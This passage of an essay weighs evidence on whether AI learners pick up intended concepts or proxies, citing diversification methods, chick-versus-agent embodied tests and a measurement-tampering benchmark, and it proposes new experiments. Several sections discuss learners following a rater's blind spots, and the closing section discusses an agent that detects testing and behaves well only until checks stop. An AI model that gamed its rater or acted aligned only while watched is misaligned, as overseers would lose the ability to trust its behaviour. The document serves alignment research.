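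Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, made existing datasets harder by removing every training example that separated the intended feature from the proxy. In their version of the bird photographs, waterbirds always appear on water and landbirds on land during training. A pair of ordinarily trained networks scored 34.8 per cent on the combination of bird and background they handled worst. A network that used only the background would score 0 there, so these networks had learned something about the birds but relied mostly on the proxy. In other tasks of this kind, *Agree to Disagree* (2022) found that ordinarily trained networks used only the simplest feature. *Alignment can improve generalisation* reports the same result in CoinRun, where the simplest feature was "go to the right".

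Lee and colleagues' method, DivDis, gives one network two outputs. Training makes both fit the labels but pushes their answers on unlabelled pictures towards statistical independence, so that one may rely on the bird and the other on the background. The researchers then ask for the labels of a few pictures on which the outputs disagree most, and keep the more accurate output. This raised the worst result on the birds to 82.4 per cent. With 4 such labels, DivDis did better than two other methods with 128.

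*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) instead makes the outputs disagree confidently on a limited share of the pictures, where they already disagree most. This method relies on the natural abstraction hypothesis, since it assumes that the boundaries of human concepts lie where there are few examples. On several image and language tasks, the outputs matched concepts that people recognise. This supports the optimists' view that the intended concept is available, though Daniels and colleagues warn that outputs can also learn to disagree about something irrelevant.

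These methods take special effort, and *Unraveling the key components of OOD generalization via diversification* found that their success depends heavily on how the unlabelled data are distributed. A commenter on HappyFaces objected that the task is mostly sorting pictures into four clusters. The results of ordinary training are better evidence about what happens by default, and they favour the pessimists. But a classifier only labels things, so the tests that matter most for the dispute need a learner that acts on what it values.

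### Raising machines and chicks in the same surroundings

*Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proposed an "embodied Turing test", which would compare machines with animals at skills such as building dams, as beavers do. Justin Wood's laboratory and its collaborators turned the idea into the Newborn Embodied Turing Test. They raise chicks in chambers and artificial agents in virtual copies of those chambers, then give both the same trials.

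Garimella, Pak and colleagues (2024), in *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation*, used data from 35 chicks that spent their first days with one object turning in front of one background, so the two always appeared together, like "diamond" and "shiny". In the tests, the familiar object and a new one appeared on familiar and new backgrounds in every combination. The measure was the share of time a learner spent near the familiar object, with 50 per cent meaning no preference. The chicks scored well above 50 per cent on all backgrounds.

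The artificial agents received a reward in proportion to how much of their view the object filled. Nearly all learned to approach it, but in the tests they relied on the background. When both objects stood on familiar backgrounds, or both on new ones, the basic agents showed no preference, so they seem to have learned little about which object they were following. Larger visual networks, memory, motion-sensitive "eyes" and ten times as much training did not change this pattern.

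An earlier version had a less suitable reward. Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*, rewarded machines only for novelty, which gave them little reason to stay with a familiar object. All the chicks became attached to their object, compared with 37 per cent of the machines. From new angles, 87 per cent of the chicks and 5 per cent of the machines recognised it. Another 21 per cent of the machines preferred a different object that looked more like the original images. Although the machines all had the same design, they differed from one another much more than the chicks did.

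Pessimists can point out that hardly any of the machines learned to prefer the object itself, while optimists can answer that the chicks found the natural concept with almost no variety in their experience. Garimella and colleagues suspect that chicks use movement to separate objects from backgrounds, which would be an innate bias in learning rather than an innate concept of the object.

Because these results are already known, a new prediction has to concern different machines. If Pope is right that forming human values doesn't require very precise settings, one might expect a general learning system with chick-like experience to follow the object without a special rule for finding objects. Byrnes's theory suggests that designers would have to supply more of what the chick inherits. The programme's latest position is between these two. In the abstract of the talk *Using digital twins to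 probe the origins of intelligence*, Wood (2026) reports that perceptual and cognitive abilities can emerge from general-purpose networks in bodies with the right structure.

### A learner that already has the concepts

Turner's central claim is that an agent with a rich world model can connect reward to "diamond" directly. Researchers could test this by giving the same rewards to two groups of agents in rooms where every diamond is shiny. One group would start with a world model that already contains the concepts "diamond" and "shiny", and the other would start with random weights. Each group would then choose among dull diamonds, shiny glass and pebbles.

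Turner could reasonably object that his plan includes sapphires and other objects that bring no reward. The experiment should therefore also include runs with separating cases in 0.1, 1 and 10 per cent of the training rooms, to find the smallest share at which an agent prefers the dull diamond to the glass. In the mazes of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, agents trained from scratch needed between 1 and 10 per cent. Ordinary variety might well be enough if an agent with a world model needed only one room in 10,000, but having the concept first would have helped very little if it still needed one in ten.

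The closest attempt is another part of the chick experiment. Garimella and colleagues gave some agents powerful visual networks already trained on other images, including Segment Anything, which is built to separate objects from their surroundings. These agents also failed. But parts of the networks distinguished the object from the background, so the researchers suspect that the agents had trouble finding out which features to use.

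Other work from the same programme supports this reading. Pak and colleagues report that visual networks can learn to represent an object independently of the viewing angle in these chambers. But researchers usually check this by training a classifier on top of the network, as in *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*. This test shows what information the network's features contain, but not what an agent would do with it.

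This counts against Turner's expectation, but only moderately. A network that recognises pictures is much more limited than a world model, because it doesn't predict what the agent's actions will do. The agents also saw no case that separated the object from its background, and Turner never claimed that a world model alone would be enough.

### The same test at several sizes

If larger learners have better concepts and find better solutions, they should rely less on proxies. Researchers could repeat the diamond test with models of, say, five sizes, each about ten times larger than the last, trained on the same data. They would have to confirm that even the smallest model has both concepts. Otherwise, larger models might do better only because they have learned what a diamond is, and the test wouldn't show whether size affects what a model values.

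The shape of the trend matters as well as its direction. If the smallest of five models followed the proxy in 80 per cent of its choices and each step up in size halved that share, the largest would still follow it in 5 per cent. If the share instead levelled off at 40 per cent, that would suggest that increasing model size alone won't solve the problem.

The chick experiment compared three sizes of visual network, from three layers to 18, and the larger ones did no better. That range is far too small for us to conclude much about today's models. Results from language models conflict. Larger students copied fewer of their weak supervisors' mistakes, but according to the summary of Evans's interview with Qureshi, stronger models are more vulnerable to emergent misalignment. Perhaps size helps a learner ignore an arbitrary error and also makes it quicker to pick up a wrong but familiar character.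 A good experiment would therefore include both kinds of proxy.

### A rater with a predictable blind spot

In this test, the agent already prefers real diamonds to glass when training starts. Its rater judges everything correctly except one recognisable kind of fake, which it always accepts. For a second group of agents, the rater makes the same number of mistakes, but at random. At regular intervals, researchers copy each agent, stop the copy's learning, and offer it a real diamond or a fake with no rater present. They record how many rewards it takes before the agent values the fake half as much as the diamond.

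Two of the simple models used earlier predict different times for the shift from diamonds to a proxy. Suppose one reward in a hundred is for a fake. In the description-length model, encoding a simple pattern in the mistakes begins to shorten the total description after about 250 labels. In the weighted-sum model, each fake removes 5 per cent of the weight on "diamond", so the weight halves after about 14 fakes, or 1,400 rewards. Turner imagined giving between 50 and 1,000 rewards. If an agent still preferred diamonds after 100,000 rewards, that would be strong evidence against both calculations and against the pessimists' view.

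Daniels and colleagues come closest to this with a benchmark called "Diamond in a Vault". A network learns to predict several measurements that are supposed to show whether a diamond is safe. The measurements are always accurate in the trusted training cases, but someone may have tampered with them in the other cases. There, the network has to distinguish real successes from fakes. The score is the probability that it ranks a random real success above a random fake, so guessing gives 0.5.

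The best method scored 0.985, and ACE came within 0.01 of it without using any measurements from the untrusted cases. So a network can separate "the diamond is safe" from "the measurements look good" even when both fit all its labelled data. However, the researchers built in the knowledge that tampering occurs only when the real outcome is bad. They also measured whether a method could recover the intended concept, not when ordinary training would abandon it. The weak-to-strong experiments are closer to ordinary training, but their student models didn't pursue goals.

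### The predictions side by side

Few of the people in this dispute have made predictions about these exact experiments. In the table, "inferred" marks a prediction based on a person's general position, and that person might reject the prediction.

| Test | Hopeful prediction | Pessimistic prediction |
|---|---|---|
| World model before reward | Turner: the agent values diamonds strongly, possibly among other things. It needs far fewer separating cases than an agent that starts from nothing (inferred). | Soares: the agent acquires goals about glitter and being close to diamonds. A world model changes this little (inferred). |
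| Several model sizes | Belrose and Pope: reliance on the proxy falls steadily with size (inferred from their view that alignment gets easier). | Armstrong: there is no dependable fall with size (inferred from his view that scaling is unreliable). |
| Predictable rater mistakes | Turner: occasional mistakes do little harm, at least in short training. | Byrnes and Wentworth: the learner comes to follow the mistakes. More capable learners do so sooner (inferred). |
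| Machines and chicks | Pope: general learning and similar experience are enough for a machine to follow the object (inferred). | Byrnes: the gap remains until designers add more of the chick's innate machinery (inferred). |

Wentworth is hopeful about shared concepts but appears on the pessimistic side for the rater's mistakes. A success in the world-model test and a failure in the rater test would fit his views well, but Turner and Soares would each have something to explain.

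### Options that no test contains

A test shows only how an agent chooses among the options it includes. Suppose an agent's weights are 0.9 for "diamond" and 0.1 for "shiny", and the brightest glass in the test room gives "shiny" an activation of 2. The agent values a dull diamond at 0.9 and the glass at 0.2, so it passes every time. Outside the test room, it finds a mirror that gives "shiny" an activation of 10, values it at 1, and chooses it over the diamond. A thousand correct choices in a row would show with 95 per cent confidence that the agent fails in fewer than about 0.3 per cent of similar cases, but this result would not cover mirrors, which were not in the test.

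Researchers could try to get around this by reading the value function directly. Because it scores thoughts, they could in principle check how it rates a plan to rewrite the sensor's software, without letting the agent carry the plan out. But Daniels and colleagues judged in 2025 that methods for understanding networks from the inside were far from being able to reliably predict behaviour in new conditions. In CoinRun, the value function's rating of the end wall didn't even match the agent's movements.

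For values less definite than diamonds, there may also be no correct answer to test against. *Value generalisation 2* points out that observations can correct an AI's predictions, but no comparable fact settles how a human value extends to an unprecedented case. Researchers can test a learner's concept of flourishing in cases where people agree, but not in the strange futures where both sides most expect trouble.

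A capable learner may also recognise that it is being tested. *Stated values, revealed habits* argues that this hardly matters for a mathematics problem, which a model can't solve by knowing that someone is watching, but matters a great deal for a moral dilemma. It finds that current benchmarks of this kind largely fail to predict what systems do when their choices matter. The diamond tests have the same weakness once an agent understands that it is being tested, because one that wanted glitter could choose diamonds until the researchers stopped checking.
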